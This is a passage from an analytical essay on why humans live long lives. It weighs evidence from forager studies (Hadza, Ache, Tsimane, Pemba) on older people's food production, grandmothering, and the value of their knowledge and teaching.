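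Pretelli and colleagues take this as support for embodied capital theory, since children take longer to become good at getting the harder foods. This answers the objection that children can collect plenty of fruit, because the theory doesn't require fruit picking to be difficult. But tubers and game also take more strength, and few of the studies measured size, strength and knowledge separately. Most also covered only one type of food, so some of the differences between foods could come from differences between societies or research methods. Pretelli and colleagues acknowledge that children become able to get these foods through an unknown mixture of learning and growing.

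Comparisons between children and adults can also mislead because people choose when to forage. Gurven and colleagues point out that children may go out only when shellfish are abundant, while adults go out on bad days too. Adults may also tell children where to look. Both would make children seem closer to adult ability than they are.

*Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania* (Pretelli, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues, 2023) measured knowledge directly. The villagers on this island live mainly from farming, fishing and forest products, and most of the foragers are children and young adults. The researchers tested 93 people by asking them to list local animals, answer 50 questions about nature and identify organisms in 27 pictures. They also measured height and grip strength and recorded what people brought back from 370 foraging trips.

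By the age of 10, children collected about 80 percent as much shellfish as the most productive age group, but their success rate with snares was only about 30 percent of the highest rate. This again suggests that harder tasks take longer to master. But people who knew more did not bring back more, and if anything, the estimated effect of knowledge was slightly negative for both shellfish and snares. Taller people collected more shellfish, perhaps because longer legs let them cover more ground.

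The snare result is weak evidence because only 31 of 724 snares caught anything and the oldest trapper was 26. The shellfish result is more reliable, but according to the theory, shellfish are among the foods people master early. The knowledge test was also very broad, with questions about medicinal plants and ocean fish that were irrelevant to finding shellfish. None of the foragers was hunting large game, which is where, according to the theory, knowledge matters most.

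Pretelli and colleagues also suggest that foragers share what they know. People usually went out in groups of three or four. Shellfish collectors get much more when the tide is unusually low, but only one of them has to know when that will be. Boys setting snares discuss where to put them and correct one another's work. One person's knowledge could therefore raise everyone else's harvest as much as their own. If so, records of what each person brings in would understate what a knowledgeable older person contributes. The Pemba data can't confirm this, because the study didn't compare groups with and without a knowledgeable member.

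### Changing tasks and tending gardens

Older people can also keep up their output by doing work that suits them better. Walker and colleagues believe that Ache men past their peak spend more of their time out of camp collecting honey, fruit, larvae and palm products. Part of the apparent decline in their hunting would then come from the researchers' calculation, which divided the meat each man obtained by all his hours out of camp.

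Suppose a man of 38 can get 900 kcal an hour by hunting or 650 by collecting honey and palm starch, while a man of 62 can get 450 by hunting or 550 by collecting. If the younger man hunts, the older man produces 50 percent less than him by hunting too, but only 39 percent less by collecting. The older man is worse at both tasks, but he gives up less meat for each kilocalorie of honey or starch. Economists call this a comparative advantage, which a person has in a task when they give up less other output than someone else would for each unit they produce.

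Ache men of different ages also divide the work within a hunt. Young men who may not carry a bow climb trees to drive monkeys out, and more experienced men shoot them. Older men make bows and arrows for boys, and when the boys wound a large animal, they usually call older hunters to help track it. A kill listed under one person's name in the food records can therefore depend on another's skill.

Gardening extends productive life even further. It is less demanding than hunting and, on Davison and Gurven's averages, yields about three times as much food an hour as foraging, so gardeners can slow down much more and still produce enough. Someone working at half the average rate would need about 2.3 hours of gardening to produce 2,500 kcal, compared with 6.9 hours of foraging. A frail person might manage 2.3 hours every day, but probably not 6.9. However, gardening is too recent to explain why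 humans evolved long lives.

### If skill peaks early and falls slowly

Embodied capital theory requires adults to stay productive long enough to make up for the resources used to raise and teach them, but it doesn't require skill to peak in middle age. On the average curve from the 40 sites, a hunter has about nine-tenths as much skill between 45 and 65 as he had between 25 and 45. If he hunts for nearly as many hours, those later years add substantially to what he produces over his lifetime.

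An early peak is a bigger problem for the theory's account of childhood. Kaplan and colleagues report that 20-year-old Ache hunters get only a quarter of the best adult return per hour, which suggests that they still have much to learn. If most 18-year-olds elsewhere already have 89 percent of their maximum skill, adults have much less left to learn about hunting than the Ache evidence suggests. Most of the learning would happen before 18, when children are also growing, and the effects of learning and growth are difficult to separate.

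Slow decline also fits more than one explanation. Skill may have made long life worthwhile, as Kaplan and colleagues argue. Or humans may have evolved to age slowly for another reason, such as the help grandmothers gave, and then had more years in which to use their skills. Walker and colleagues describe a similar rival view, in which low adult death rates led to slow growth and a long childhood, and extra learning was a side effect. Measuring hunters' skill at different ages can't show whether skill or long life came first.

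The evidence is also mostly about men. Koster and colleagues had too few records from women to generalize about them, and the Ache and Tsimane hunting studies tracked men's returns. Yet women's long lives after menopause are the hardest to explain with Hamilton's theory. The evidence for late peaks in women's work comes mainly from tasks such as digging roots, and there the Hiwi results fit the theory but the Hadza results do not.

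## Do grandmothers' food and care keep grandchildren alive?

Hadza women may master digging by early adulthood, but they keep digging for decades. In the mid-1980s, researchers living in Hadza camps noticed how hard women past menopause worked, which led to the best-known version of the grandmother hypothesis. Their evidence is about hours of work and children's weight. The evidence on whether grandmothers keep children alive is more mixed and comes mostly from other peoples.

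### Older women's hours

Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones found in *Hardworking Hadza grandmothers* (1989) that women past childbearing age foraged for longer than younger women and brought in about as much food per hour. They gave a fuller account in *Hadza Women's Time Allocation, Offspring Provisioning, and the Evolution of Long Postmenopausal Life Spans* (1997). Between September 1985 and July 1986, Hawkes and O'Connell lived with groups of 35 to 75 Hadza in five successive camps. On each observation day, they walked through camp about 13 times, noted what everyone was doing, and used daily logs to fill in where absent people had gone. After about 1,700 of these rounds, they could estimate how 90 people spent their days.

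Nine Hadza women past menopause spent an average of 36.8 hours a week getting food, compared with 27.6 hours for 18 women of childbearing age and 28.9 for 14 adult men. These hours include walking, resting and minding children during the trips. The older women spent most of their extra nine hours, compared with the younger women, on tubers, mainly a deep-rooted plant called //ekwa.

Small children can't get this food for themselves. *Grandmothering and the evolution of Homo erectus* (O'Connell, Hawkes and Blurton Jones, 1999) reports that women can dig up to 2,000 kcal of //ekwa an hour, while preadolescent children rarely manage more than 200 and those under eight don't try. Women in their sixties and early seventies often dug as much per hour as their younger relatives.

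The rate for a whole foraging trip is lower than the rate while digging. Davison and Gurven report a hunter-gatherer average of 729 kcal per hour of work. At that rate, nine extra hours a week would bring in about 940 kcal a day, about two-thirds of what the four-year-old in the earlier example of a young family needed from others.

### Who feeds a weaned child?

The 1997 study is best known for linking women's foraging hours to children's weight. If a mother's foraging feeds her weaned children, they should gain more weight when she forages more. A new baby should weaken this link, because breastfeeding uses about 600 kcal a day and a baby makes digging harder. If an older woman then makes up the difference, the children's weight gain should rise with her foraging hours instead.

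Hawkes and colleagues divided their fieldwork into seven periods according to the foods people were gathering and where they camped. They weighed children at the start and end of five of these periods and calculated correlations between women's hours and children's weight changes. A correlation of 1 means that two things rise together perfectly, and 0 means they show no tendency to rise together.

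| Hours compared with a weaned child's weight change | Correlation, adjusted for season | Correlation, adjusted for other foraging time |
|---|---|---|
| Mother's, when she has no nursing baby | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Mother's, when she has a nursing baby | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Grandmother's, when the mother has a nursing baby | 0.00 | 0.51 |

In the right-hand column, the researchers adjusted for the child's own foraging time and, in the grandmother's row, for the mother's as well. After these adjustments, a mother's foraging hours accounted for 46 percent of the variation in her children's weight changes when she wasn't nursing. When she was nursing, her hours accounted for 13 percent and the grandmother's for 26 percent.

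Nursing mothers foraged least when the baby was youngest and increased their hours as it grew. Grandmothers foraged less as the baby got older, with a correlation of −0.77 between its age and their foraging time. This is good evidence that older women adjusted their work to the family's needs.

The evidence that their work changed the children's weight is weaker, because the correlation disappears after adjusting for season. Children lost an average of 1 kg in the late dry season and gained about 2 kg after the rains began, but gained only 0.1 to 0.2 kg in each of the other three periods. Those first two periods alone account for 81 percent of the variation in weight changes. The researchers also weighed the children on an ordinary bathroom scale in those two periods and used a more accurate electronic scale only later.

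Hawkes and colleagues reply that adjusting for season may remove a real effect, since children may do well in some seasons partly because women forage more then. This is a fair point, but leaving season out risks showing an effect that isn't real. When berries ripen, women make long trips to collect them, and children go along and eat. Grandmothers' hours and children's weight would then rise together even if the children picked all the berries they ate. Adjusting for the children's own hours only partly solves this, because an hour among ripe berries yields more food than an hour in a poor season.

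In a comment published with the paper, the anthropologists Michael Gurven and Kim Hill suggested checking whether children's weight also followed the hours of older women who weren't related to them. If it did, season would be the more likely explanation. The published reply doesn't report such a test.

The samples are also very small. The paper's table lists six or seven cases for mothers who weren't nursing. Judging by the reported p-values, those figures are degrees of freedom and the actual sample is about ten weight changes, with 29 for the children of nursing mothers. The p-values also match one-sided tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. In a two-sided test, the probability of a correlation at least as strong as 0.66 arising by chance would be about 7 percent, not the reported 3.7. The grandmother's correlation of 0.51 would still be clearly significant, but these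 tests treat repeated measurements of the same people as independent, which makes chance results look less likely than they are. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* (2023), a later account of the same work, describes the first Hadza sample as small.

The study also had no comparison group. Every nursing mother had an older woman helping her, so we can't tell from the study how children would have fared without one. Hawkes and colleagues used "grandmother" for any older woman who regularly fed and looked after a younger woman's children. Of the eight they identified, only two were helping a daughter. Two were helping a son's wife, two a niece, one a granddaughter and one a more distant relative. Under Hamilton's rule, a woman has less reason to feed her niece's child than her own grandchild, because their relatedness is 0.125 instead of 0.25.

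### From tubers to long life

Hawkes and colleagues published a version of the grandmother hypothesis in 1998 to explain why women live so long after they stop having children. Some other versions are meant to explain why women stop at around 50, but this one isn't, because female chimpanzees lose their fertility at a similar age.

Hawkes and Blurton Jones set out the argument in *Human Age Structures, Paleodemography, and the Grandmother Hypothesis*. As eastern and southern Africa became drier and more seasonal, fruit that small children could pick probably became scarcer, while plants that store food underground did well. Mothers who relied on these plants had to keep feeding their children after weaning, which would delay the next birth. But an older woman without a baby could feed the weaned children, so her daughter could have another baby sooner. Women who stayed strong longer would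 have more grandchildren, who would inherit some of that vigour, so over many generations people would come to age more slowly.

O'Connell and colleagues suggested in 1999 that this process began with *Homo erectus*, which appeared about 1.8 million years ago. They connect it with the biologist Eric Charnov's model of mammal life histories. In the model, when fewer adults die each year, it is safer to delay having young and keep growing, so species with long adult lives mature late. Among other primates, late-maturing species also have babies less often. Humans mature later than the great apes but have babies more often, which makes sense if mothers have help.

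This pattern fits the hypothesis but isn't a strong test of it. Researchers already knew that humans mature late and have closely spaced births. Embodied capital theory also explains the late maturity, and help from fathers or older children could explain the short birth intervals. A stronger test would check whether women with an older helper have their next baby sooner than similar women without one. Gurven and Hill pointed out in 1997 that nobody had shown this.

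They and another commentator, Raymond Hames, also asked why men live so long. Hawkes and colleagues answered that long-lived mothers would have long-lived sons as well as daughters. That could be true, but it would make men's long lives a by-product of women's, even though older men produce large food surpluses in several of the societies described above.

### Did men's hunting feed their families?

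The main rival to this account is the hunting hypothesis, which holds that men hunted large animals to feed their partners and children, and that this led to the human family. In *Targeting the Hunting Hypothesis*, O'Connell, Hawkes and Blurton Jones (2025) review the Hadza evidence against it and restate the grandmother hypothesis as the alternative. They argue that older women's foraging lengthened human lives, and that lasting couples then formed because men guarded their partners from rivals. On this view, longer lives increased competition among men. Men can remain fertile long after women's fertility ends, so a population with more old people has more fertile men for each fertile woman.

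*Hadza Men's Follows, 1985–1986* (O'Connell, Hawkes and Blurton Jones, 2024) provides some of the most detailed evidence, from 570 hours spent accompanying 15 men and teenage boys on 73 trips. The men often went after large animals but rarely got one. When they did, people from their own and other camps shared the meat, and successful hunters' children got no detectable advantage. The small game the men took weighed about 1 percent as much as the large animals, and they ate nearly all of it before they returned. They also found honey, and they and their companions ate more than half of it while they were still out.

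In the 1997 study, children lost weight during the late dry season, when hunters acquired 27 large carcasses in 47 days. They gained weight in the next period, when hunters killed one impala in 18 days. Hawkes and colleagues take this as evidence that hunting is an unreliable way to feed children. But the children might have lost even more weight without the meat, so season confounds this comparison, as it does the one for grandmothers.

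Some of the team's own evidence also seems to favour the hunting hypothesis. Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones (2001), in *Hunting and Nuclear Families*, acknowledge that the wives and children of better Hadza hunters were better nourished. They question whether the hunters' meat was the reason, since the Hadza share meat widely. Another possible reason is that better hunters have harder-working wives.

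The case that Hadza men don't hunt mainly to feed their own children is fairly strong, but it doesn't show that grandmothers supply most of what children eat. Hawkes and colleagues themselves say that hunters provide a substantial part of the average diet of Hadza women and children. If everyone in camp shares a giraffe, all the children get meat, though the hunter's own may get no more than their neighbours' children.

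These publications also rely heavily on the same 1980s fieldwork, so the 2024 and 2025 papers don't repeat the original study on a new sample. In *Controversies and Unfinished Business in Hadza Demography and Evolutionary Ecology* (2024), Blurton Jones still lists grandmothers and men's help among the topics under discussion.

### The Ache and Hiwi

Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado tested the value of grandmothers among the Ache, using family histories from 1890 to 1970, when the Ache lived entirely by foraging. According to Hawkes and colleagues, children were more likely to survive if they had a living grandmother past menopause, and adults had more children if their own mother was alive, but neither difference was statistically significant. Hill and Hurtado calculated that these differences also couldn't explain why women stop having children when they do.

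In one of three replies, Hawkes and colleagues argued that Ache men supplied more than 85 percent of the calories in the 1980s, so losing a grandmother would affect a child's diet less than it would among the Hadza. This is reasonable, but it means the hypothesis applies mainly where women provide a large share of the food. Hames pointed out that if early humans lived more like the Ache, evolution would have favoured hardworking grandmothers much less strongly.

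Their second reply was that comparing women with and without a living mother understates the value of help, because an aunt or mother-in-law can step in. Suppose 70 percent of children survive with an older helper and 60 percent without one. If every woman with a living mother gets help, and 80 percent of the others find a substitute, the survival rates will be 70 and 68 percent. A study that recorded only whether the grandmother was alive would find a difference of two percentage points, even though help raises survival by ten.

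Hawkes and colleagues also said that Hill and Hurtado had tested the wrong version of the hypothesis. An older woman's help may not make up for the children she could have had, but it may still be enough to favour living longer once she can't have any more. This argument addresses the calculation about menopause, but not the weak effects on survival and fertility.

Hill and Hurtado's later study, *Cooperative breeding in South American hunter–gatherers* (2009), measured food instead of deaths. It examined how much food Ache and Hiwi people of each age and sex provided to couples with dependent children. They found that couples needed help, but it came mainly from men, including young husbands and unmarried men. The results did not support the idea that women past childbearing age are the main providers for their younger relatives.

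The objection about substitutes doesn't apply here, because the researchers measured the food itself. Defenders can reply that men's share of the diet is unusually high in these societies, or that a grandmother's help can matter even if she isn't the main provider, since a little food at weaning may help more than a larger amount at another time. But that is a weaker claim than the one usually drawn from the Hadza, and we can't tell from the study whether it is true.

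### Minding children

Older women might help more by looking after children than by feeding them. Gurven and Hill suggested that where grandmothers don't gather foods that are too hard for children to gather, they might protect children from accidents and predators. The 1997 Hadza study couldn't test this properly because the researchers recorded only one activity at a time. If a woman held a child while grinding baobab fruit, they counted her as processing food. Another commentator, Carol Worthman, objected that this method can hide important features of childcare, since people often mind children while doing something else. Hawkes and colleagues replied that they had chosen the rule to study food, and that questions about childcare would need a different one.

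In *Hunter-gatherer children's close-proximity networks*, Chaudhary, Page and colleagues (2024) used wearable sensors to record who spent time near young Agta and BaYaka children. Siblings, other young people and unrelated campmates spent a lot of time near the children. Grandmothers' involvement was modest, particularly among the Agta.

This counts against the idea that grandmothers are usually the main babysitters. It is weaker evidence against the Hadza account, in which an older woman helps by leaving camp to dig for the child's food, because a sensor would record her as absent while she did so. Sensors also can't distinguish someone watching a toddler from someone who happens to be sitting nearby.

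The primatologist Takayoshi Kano argued in 1997 that adolescent girls should make better helpers than old women, because helping also gives them practice for raising their own children. Hawkes and colleagues replied that a young mother doesn't yet have older children to help her. Grandmothers may therefore matter most for a woman's first few children, and siblings for the later ones. A study that averages over all children could miss this difference.

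### Do children with a living grandmother survive more often?

The best-known review of child survival, *Who keeps children alive?* (Sear and Mace, 2008), covers 45 studies of mostly non-foraging populations, past and present. In almost all of them, at least one relative besides the mother improved children's chances of survival. Maternal grandmothers tended to improve them, while the results for paternal grandmothers varied more. Fathers made a difference in only about a third of the studies.

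Uncertain paternity may partly explain the difference between maternal and paternal grandmothers, but probably not fully. If men are the biological fathers of 90 percent of their supposed children, a paternal grandmother's average relatedness to her son's children falls only from 0.25 to 0.225. Where families live may matter more. A woman who moves to her husband's camp may have her mother-in-law nearby and her own mother far away. A mother may also find it easier to ask her own mother for help.

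*Demography of grandmothering* (2025), a study of the Agta, notes that researchers have linked grandmothers to good outcomes more often than they have any other helpers, but that the evidence does not consistently show a benefit.

Even a clear link between having a living grandmother and surviving childhood wouldn't prove that grandmothers keep children alive, because the same conditions can help both to survive. Suppose two villages have 100 children each, only one village has clean water, and grandmothers don't affect whether children survive in either. In the village with clean water, 80 percent of children have a living grandmother and 80 percent of children survive. In the other, the figures are 40 and 60 percent. If a researcher combines the two villages, 73 percent of children with a living grandmother survive, compared with 65 percent of the rest, entirely because of the difference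 in water.

Families can also share wealth, good land or genes that protect against disease. Younger mothers are also more likely to have a living mother, and a mother's age can affect her baby's health. Other biases work in the opposite direction. If grandmothers move in with the families that are struggling most, their help will look less useful than it is.

Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing siblings born before and after their grandmother died, since they share a mother and usually a home. They can also compare living grandmothers who are nearby with those far away. If only nearby grandmothers improve survival, inherited good health is a less likely explanation. The child's age also helps separate possible causes, because food from a grandmother should matter most around weaning, while clean water should help at every age.

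The grandmother hypothesis makes predictions about births as well as child survival. If a grandmother's food lets her daughter have babies closer together, each child's chance of survival might stay the same while the number of surviving grandchildren rises. So a study that finds no effect on survival can't rule out the hypothesis unless it also looks at births.

### What applies beyond the Hadza

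The most general finding is that mothers rarely raise children alone. Older women often help, and among the Tsimane, grandfathers also give food. But the main helper differs between societies, and can be a grandmother, sibling, unmarried man or neighbour.

The detailed Hadza pattern, in which an older woman digs more after a birth and the weaned children's weight rises and falls with her work, has much narrower support. This pattern depends on a staple food that old women can get but small children can't. The Ache and Hiwi results suggest that older women's foraging matters less where men bring in most of the food.

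How important grandmothers were in human evolution therefore depends partly on what early humans ate. Gurven and Hill argued that archaeological finds show that humans ate substantial amounts of meat over the past several hundred thousand years. Hawkes and colleagues replied that bones and stone tools can't show whether fathers fed their own children. Neither point settles how much of the diet came from tubers, or whether old women dug them.

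## What do older foragers know and pass on?

A woman who can no longer dig tubers may still know where the best patches are and what people ate the last time the rains failed. Sharing this knowledge is one of the services that count towards her residual value.

Claims about older people's knowledge can mean four things: that they know more than the young, that others consider them experts, that they teach what they know, or that their teaching improves other people's lives. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. For example, a man may know sixty myths without telling any, or a grandmother may teach a girl to weave a kind of hat that people no longer wear.

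Much of the detailed evidence comes from one survey. In 2006, the anthropologist Eric Schniter and six Tsimane researchers interviewed 421 Tsimane people aged 15 to 86 in eight villages. Three papers draw on these interviews:

- Schniter, Gurven and colleagues (2015), in *Skill Ontogeny Among Tsimane Forager-Horticulturalists*, studied how well people thought they could do things and whom they considered experts.
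- Schniter, Wilcox and colleagues (2017), in *Information Transmission and the Oral Tradition*, studied who knew traditional stories, who told them and where they had learned them.
- Schniter, Kaplan and Gurven (2022), in *Cultural transmission vectors of essential knowledge and skills among Tsimane forager-farmers*, studied who had helped people learn each skill.

None of the three measured whether anyone ate better, stayed healthier or lived longer because of what an older person had taught them.

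### Which skills peak late?

The 2015 paper started from 92 skills that Tsimane people considered important, including hunting, weaving, healing sick children and speaking in front of a group. For each skill, the interviewers asked people whether they could do it, when they had learned it and whether they did it well. They also asked for the names of up to three experts and collected 22,170 nominations in all.

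People had learned at least 90% of their skills by age 20, and nobody reported learning a new one after 40. Hagen treats this as one reason to revise embodied capital theory. But people rated their own ability highest between ages 45 and 60, and others were most likely to name them as experts at even older ages. The table gives the probable age range for the peak in expert nominations.

| Type of skill | Women | Men |
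|---|---|---|
| Social and market skills | 36–43 | 40–46 |
| Childcare and reproduction | 45–57 | 38–86 |
| Food production | 36–77 | 63–72 |
| Chores and crafts | 59–77 | 55–86 |
| Music and stories | 65–77 | 66–86 |

Some of these ranges are too wide to tell us much, but the late peak for music and stories is clear in both sexes.

A reputation for expertise in food production isn't the same as ability. Tsimane men's food surplus peaks in their late forties, but men were most likely to be considered experts between 62 and 70, even for food work that takes strength, such as hunting and clearing fields. They may know more by then than they can put into practice. But Schniter and colleagues also suggest that people may favour older names regardless of ability, and that reputations take time to spread, in which case a man of 65 may be nominated for his hunting at 45.

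Self-ratings have a different problem, because older people who could no longer do something often said they didn't have the skill, and interviewers then didn't ask how well they did it. The ratings at late ages therefore come mostly from people who had kept the skill.

Schniter and colleagues also found that as people age, difficult skills and skills that take little strength make up a growing share of what they can do. They interpret this partly as a change of career, in which older people cultivate work that still suits them. Some of the change would happen even if they didn't. If a woman has 20 skills that take strength and 20 that don't, and she loses ten that take strength, the others rise from half of her skills to two-thirds without her learning or improving any.

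Chapman University reported in a press release, *Study suggests older adults possess important forms of expertise*, that older people also excelled most at planning, settling conflicts and delegating. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's results for social and market skills, where expert nominations peak at around age 40. That category includes tasks such as finding work with loggers, so nominations for settling conflicts may peak later, but the paper doesn't report them separately.

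### Who knows the old stories?

Only 54 of the 421 people, aged 19 to 77, knew any traditional stories. Schniter and colleagues went back to those 54 with a list of 120 stories and asked which ones they knew, which they had told and who had taught them the stories. On average, the 54 knew 32 of the stories and had told 21.

Storytelling was much more common among older people, but most of them didn't do it. About 44 percent of people over 60 told stories, compared with 5 percent of those under 30. More people over 60 played music (55 percent) or interpreted dreams (70 percent) than told stories.

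The simplest of the paper's published equations implies that the number of stories a person knows roughly doubles with each decade of age, from about 2 at age 35 to 4 at 45, 8 at 55 and 17 at 65. Most of the difference is therefore among older people, and even their average combines a few people who know dozens of stories with many who know none. The paper's best-known figure, about 11 more stories per decade of age, can't be true at every age, because the average across all 421 people was only 3.5 stories.

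Older people may know more stories because they have had longer to learn them, or because young people have stopped learning them. Schniter and colleagues report that adults in their twenties, especially men, were learning traditional stories at a rate 80 percent lower than that of people the same age 33 years earlier. Researchers who interview everyone only once can't fully separate these explanations. In either case, older people hold most of the stories today. But if the young have stopped learning them, today's age gap is weak evidence about the foragers of the past, among whom people of 30 may have known nearly as many stories as people of 60.

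The 54 people named 128 sources for their stories. Of these, 108 were older relatives, and people were more likely to name someone of their own sex. Grandparents made up 38 percent of the sources. The paper gives the parents' share as both 23 and 30 percent. Grandparents outnumber parents on either figure, though not by a wide margin for such a small sample.

Men were more than twice as likely as women to know any stories (18 percent compared with 8). Some of this difference may come from the list of stories, because the main informants who helped compile it were all men, and women may know stories that aren't on it.

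Schniter and colleagues classified 116 of the 120 stories as containing information about food production or social life. One myth, for example, links the position of the Milky Way over the Maniqui river to the right time for fishing with poison, which would be useful to someone who didn't already know when to fish. But the classification doesn't show whether the information is correct or whether anyone acts on it. The Tsimane oral tradition also includes false beliefs, such as that clothes made of homespun cotton can turn into jaguars during an eclipse.

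### Do people take up storytelling because they can do less of other work?

Schniter and colleagues argue that storytelling gives older people a new role. Older people have had decades to learn stories, and as their strength declines they gain a comparative advantage in telling them. If this is right, people should tell more of the stories they know when they are better at storytelling relative to other work. If storytelling instead depended on general ability, people who were good at everything should tell the most.

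To compare the two accounts, the researchers used expert nominations to score each person's ability. They divided the score for music, stories and dreams by the score for everything else. People with a higher ratio told a larger share of the stories they knew, while overall ability made no difference. This supports the idea of a specialised role, but other results in the same paper weaken it:

- When the researchers also took account of how many people lived nearby, the estimated effect of the ratio fell by more than half, from 0.93 to 0.40. It was then too uncertain to distinguish from zero.
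- Storytellers also had better reputations than non-storytellers for their other skills. They were relatively better at stories, but they don't look like people who had failed at everything else.
- If storytelling evolved as a way to help kin, people with more young relatives living around them should tell more of their stories. They told fewer.

Tsimane people mostly tell stories while visiting one another, often around the fire, when there is little else to do. A hunter of 40 gives up almost as little other work as a man of 70 by telling a story after dark, so lost work can't be the main reason he tells fewer stories than the older man. He may simply know fewer, or let his elders speak.

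The claim that people move into storytelling as they age is also about change within a lifetime, but the researchers interviewed each person at only one point in life. Some of the storytellers may have been good at it since they were young.

### Who teaches children?

Grandparents look much less important for skills in general. For the 2022 paper, Schniter and colleagues used answers to five questions about each skill: who taught you, who corrected you, who you watched, who encouraged you and who discouraged you. People could give up to three answers to each question. The table shows the percentage of answers that named each group.

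| Type of skill | Parents | Grandparents | Other older relatives | Same generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traditional skills | 49 | 9 | 17 | 25 |
| Childcare and reproduction | 51 | 6 | 18 | 25 |
| Music, stories and dreams | 31 | 17 | 22 | 30 |
| Traditional skills that are dying out | 41 | 16 | 19 | 24 |
| Modern and market skills | 48 | 5 | 15 | 32 |

People named grandparents most often for skills that are hard to learn but take little strength, as the theory of comparative advantage predicts. But even for music, stories and dreams, they named parents and people of their own generation more often than grandparents. The grandparents' share for this category is much lower than the 38 percent for stories alone, partly because the category also includes making instruments and singing.

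These answers depend on memory, and some people were recalling lessons from half a century earlier. Tsimane people respect their parents and may give them too much credit. Schniter and colleagues note that researchers who follow children around may see more play and more learning from other children than adults remember.

Studies of foragers do find that children learn a lot from other children. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* (Lew-Levy, Reckin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 58 publications on 34 cultures. Parents take infants along on foraging trips and give them small versions of tools. From early childhood, children spend much of their time in mixed-age groups, where they learn to gather plants and catch small animals. Among the San of southern Africa, for example, older boys show younger ones how to bait traps. By the end of middle childhood, most children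 can collect many foods competently.

Adults other than parents matter more in adolescence, when young people learn to hunt large animals and make complicated tools. Among the Chabu, foragers in Ethiopia, boys choose their own hunting teachers for hunting ability, knowledge of the forest or skill at teaching. The best choice may be a man of 45 rather than one of 70. But grandfathers were prominent in one of the review's cases, the Comanche of North America, where they taught boys to ride, shoot and hunt.

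How much teaching researchers find depends on how they define it. The anthropologist David Lancy defines it as active and systematic intervention to change what a learner does, and concludes that small-scale societies don't have it. Others include any change in a person's behaviour that helps someone else learn, such as giving a child a chore or correcting a badly made arrow. Lew-Levy and colleagues find teaching among many foragers by this broader definition, though direct instruction is rare. Many groups think children should find things out for themselves. In one San camp, a child watched closely as a man stretched a hide, and the man carried on as if nobody were there. A child can learn by watching any skilled adult, so this kind of learning doesn't make old people especially important.

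Tsimane people learn harder skills more from older relatives other than their parents, but this pattern may not hold among foragers. Lew-Levy, Ringen and colleagues (2021), in *The Life History of Learning Subsistence Skills among Hadza and BaYaka Foragers*, interviewed people in Tanzania and the Republic of Congo. They found that people did not learn harder tasks later than easier ones, or more often from adults other than their parents. Teaching was only slightly more common for harder tasks.

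A small share of the teaching could still be valuable if nobody else could provide it. Its value depends on how much less the learner would know without the older person. A grandmother's weaving lessons add little if an aunt would have taught the girl the same weave, but an afternoon learning from her might save a life if she is the only person in camp who can treat a snakebite. This is hard to judge from the review because Lew-Levy and colleagues found no studies of how forager children learn to cook, and little on medicinal plants or on women's skills generally.

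### When does teaching pay?

Teaching takes time that the teacher could spend getting food. Drawing on work by Gurven, Davison and Kraft (2020) and others, Schniter and colleagues predict more teaching when a skill takes a lot of effort to learn, when the teacher would give up little food by teaching, or when the teacher will eventually benefit from the learner's improvement.

In a simplified version, suppose that a teacher would otherwise use the time to get food for the same child. Teaching is then worthwhile if

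*G* > *w* × *h*

where *G* is the extra food the child will produce in later life because of the lessons, *w* is the food the teacher could get in an hour, and *h* is the number of hours the lessons take. If the food would go to someone else, Hamilton's rule requires weighting each side by relatedness.

Suppose 300 hours of lessons would help a boy bring in 20 kcal more a day for 20 years, or 146,000 kcal in total. His father, at 40, gets 700 kcal an hour by hunting, so he would give up 210,000 kcal to teach him. His grandfather, at 70, gets 250 kcal an hour and would give up only 75,000. Even if both men teach equally well, the lessons are worth giving only if the grandfather gives them.

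The same reasoning helps to explain why parents still do so much of the teaching. The father can teach while he hunts. If taking the boy along slows him down by a tenth, he loses only 21,000 kcal over 300 hours of hunting. The boy also sees real tracks and animals, which a grandfather who can't walk far can't show him. Old people should therefore have the greatest advantage in what they can teach in camp, such as stories, crafts and music, and these are roughly the areas where the Tsimane most often name grandparents as teachers.

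The learner's age matters too. A skill learned early is useful for more years, but an eight-year-old who isn't strong enough to spear a pig can't yet practise or use it. This fits the finding that direct instruction in hunting comes mainly in adolescence. Lew-Levy, Bombjaková and colleagues (2022), in *Costly teaching contributes to the acquisition of spear hunting skill*, found that BaYaka adolescents learn spear hunting partly through teaching that takes up the teacher's time, such as verbal instruction. So people do give up time to teach a difficult skill, but hunters still in their prime can do this teaching, and the theory doesn't require a teacher to be old.

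*G* is the quantity researchers know least about, whoever does the teaching. On Pemba, people who scored higher on tests of knowledge did not bring back more food. If knowledge has little effect on what someone produces, teaching it isn't worthwhile even when the teacher gives up nothing to do it.

### Droughts, famines and tsunamis

Old people's memories could matter most when something happens that younger people have never seen. Suppose a severe drought has a 1 in 40 chance of striking in any year, and people remember what they did in droughts after age 15. The chance that a person has lived through at least one is

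1 − (39/40)^*k*

where *k* is the number of years since they turned 15. At 25 it is about 22 percent, and at 65 about 72 percent. If nobody else knows which waterholes last or how to make a bitter root safe to eat, one old person could save the whole camp.

However, a second old person would add much less than the first, because both have lived through mostly the same droughts. An old person can also pass on the knowledge before it is needed. Once several younger people have learned where the waterholes are, the camp no longer depends on the person who told them. People can keep using the information after that person dies, whereas food has to be produced every day.

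Schniter and colleagues argue that traditional stories often contain solutions to rare and deadly problems, which would be dangerous to discover first-hand, but they describe no case in which a story helped Tsimane people survive such a problem. The stories most likely to preserve real events are among the least known. People who knew any traditional stories knew on average 16 percent of the realistic and historical ones, compared with 34 percent of those about jaguars and other wild cats.

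There are accounts of old people's knowledge saving lives elsewhere. The anthropologist Joseph Birdsell described an old man in Australia's Western Desert who led his band out of a severe drought in the 1940s. He found water partly at places he had visited in his youth and partly at places he knew from songs. These people were foragers, so this is the kind of case that would support the theory. But it is an anecdote about one band. Nobody recorded how other bands fared without such a guide, and bands that followed an old man's memory to a dry waterhole may have left no survivors to report it.

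The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 provides two better-known examples. The Moken live mainly by fishing, diving and gathering along the coasts of Thailand and Myanmar, and trade for rice. Journalists reported that older Moken on Thailand's Surin Islands knew from traditional stories that the sea's sudden retreat was a warning, and urged everyone to run to high ground. Almost the whole village survived. This is also an anecdote, since it rests on what survivors said afterwards. People might also have run from the water without the stories.

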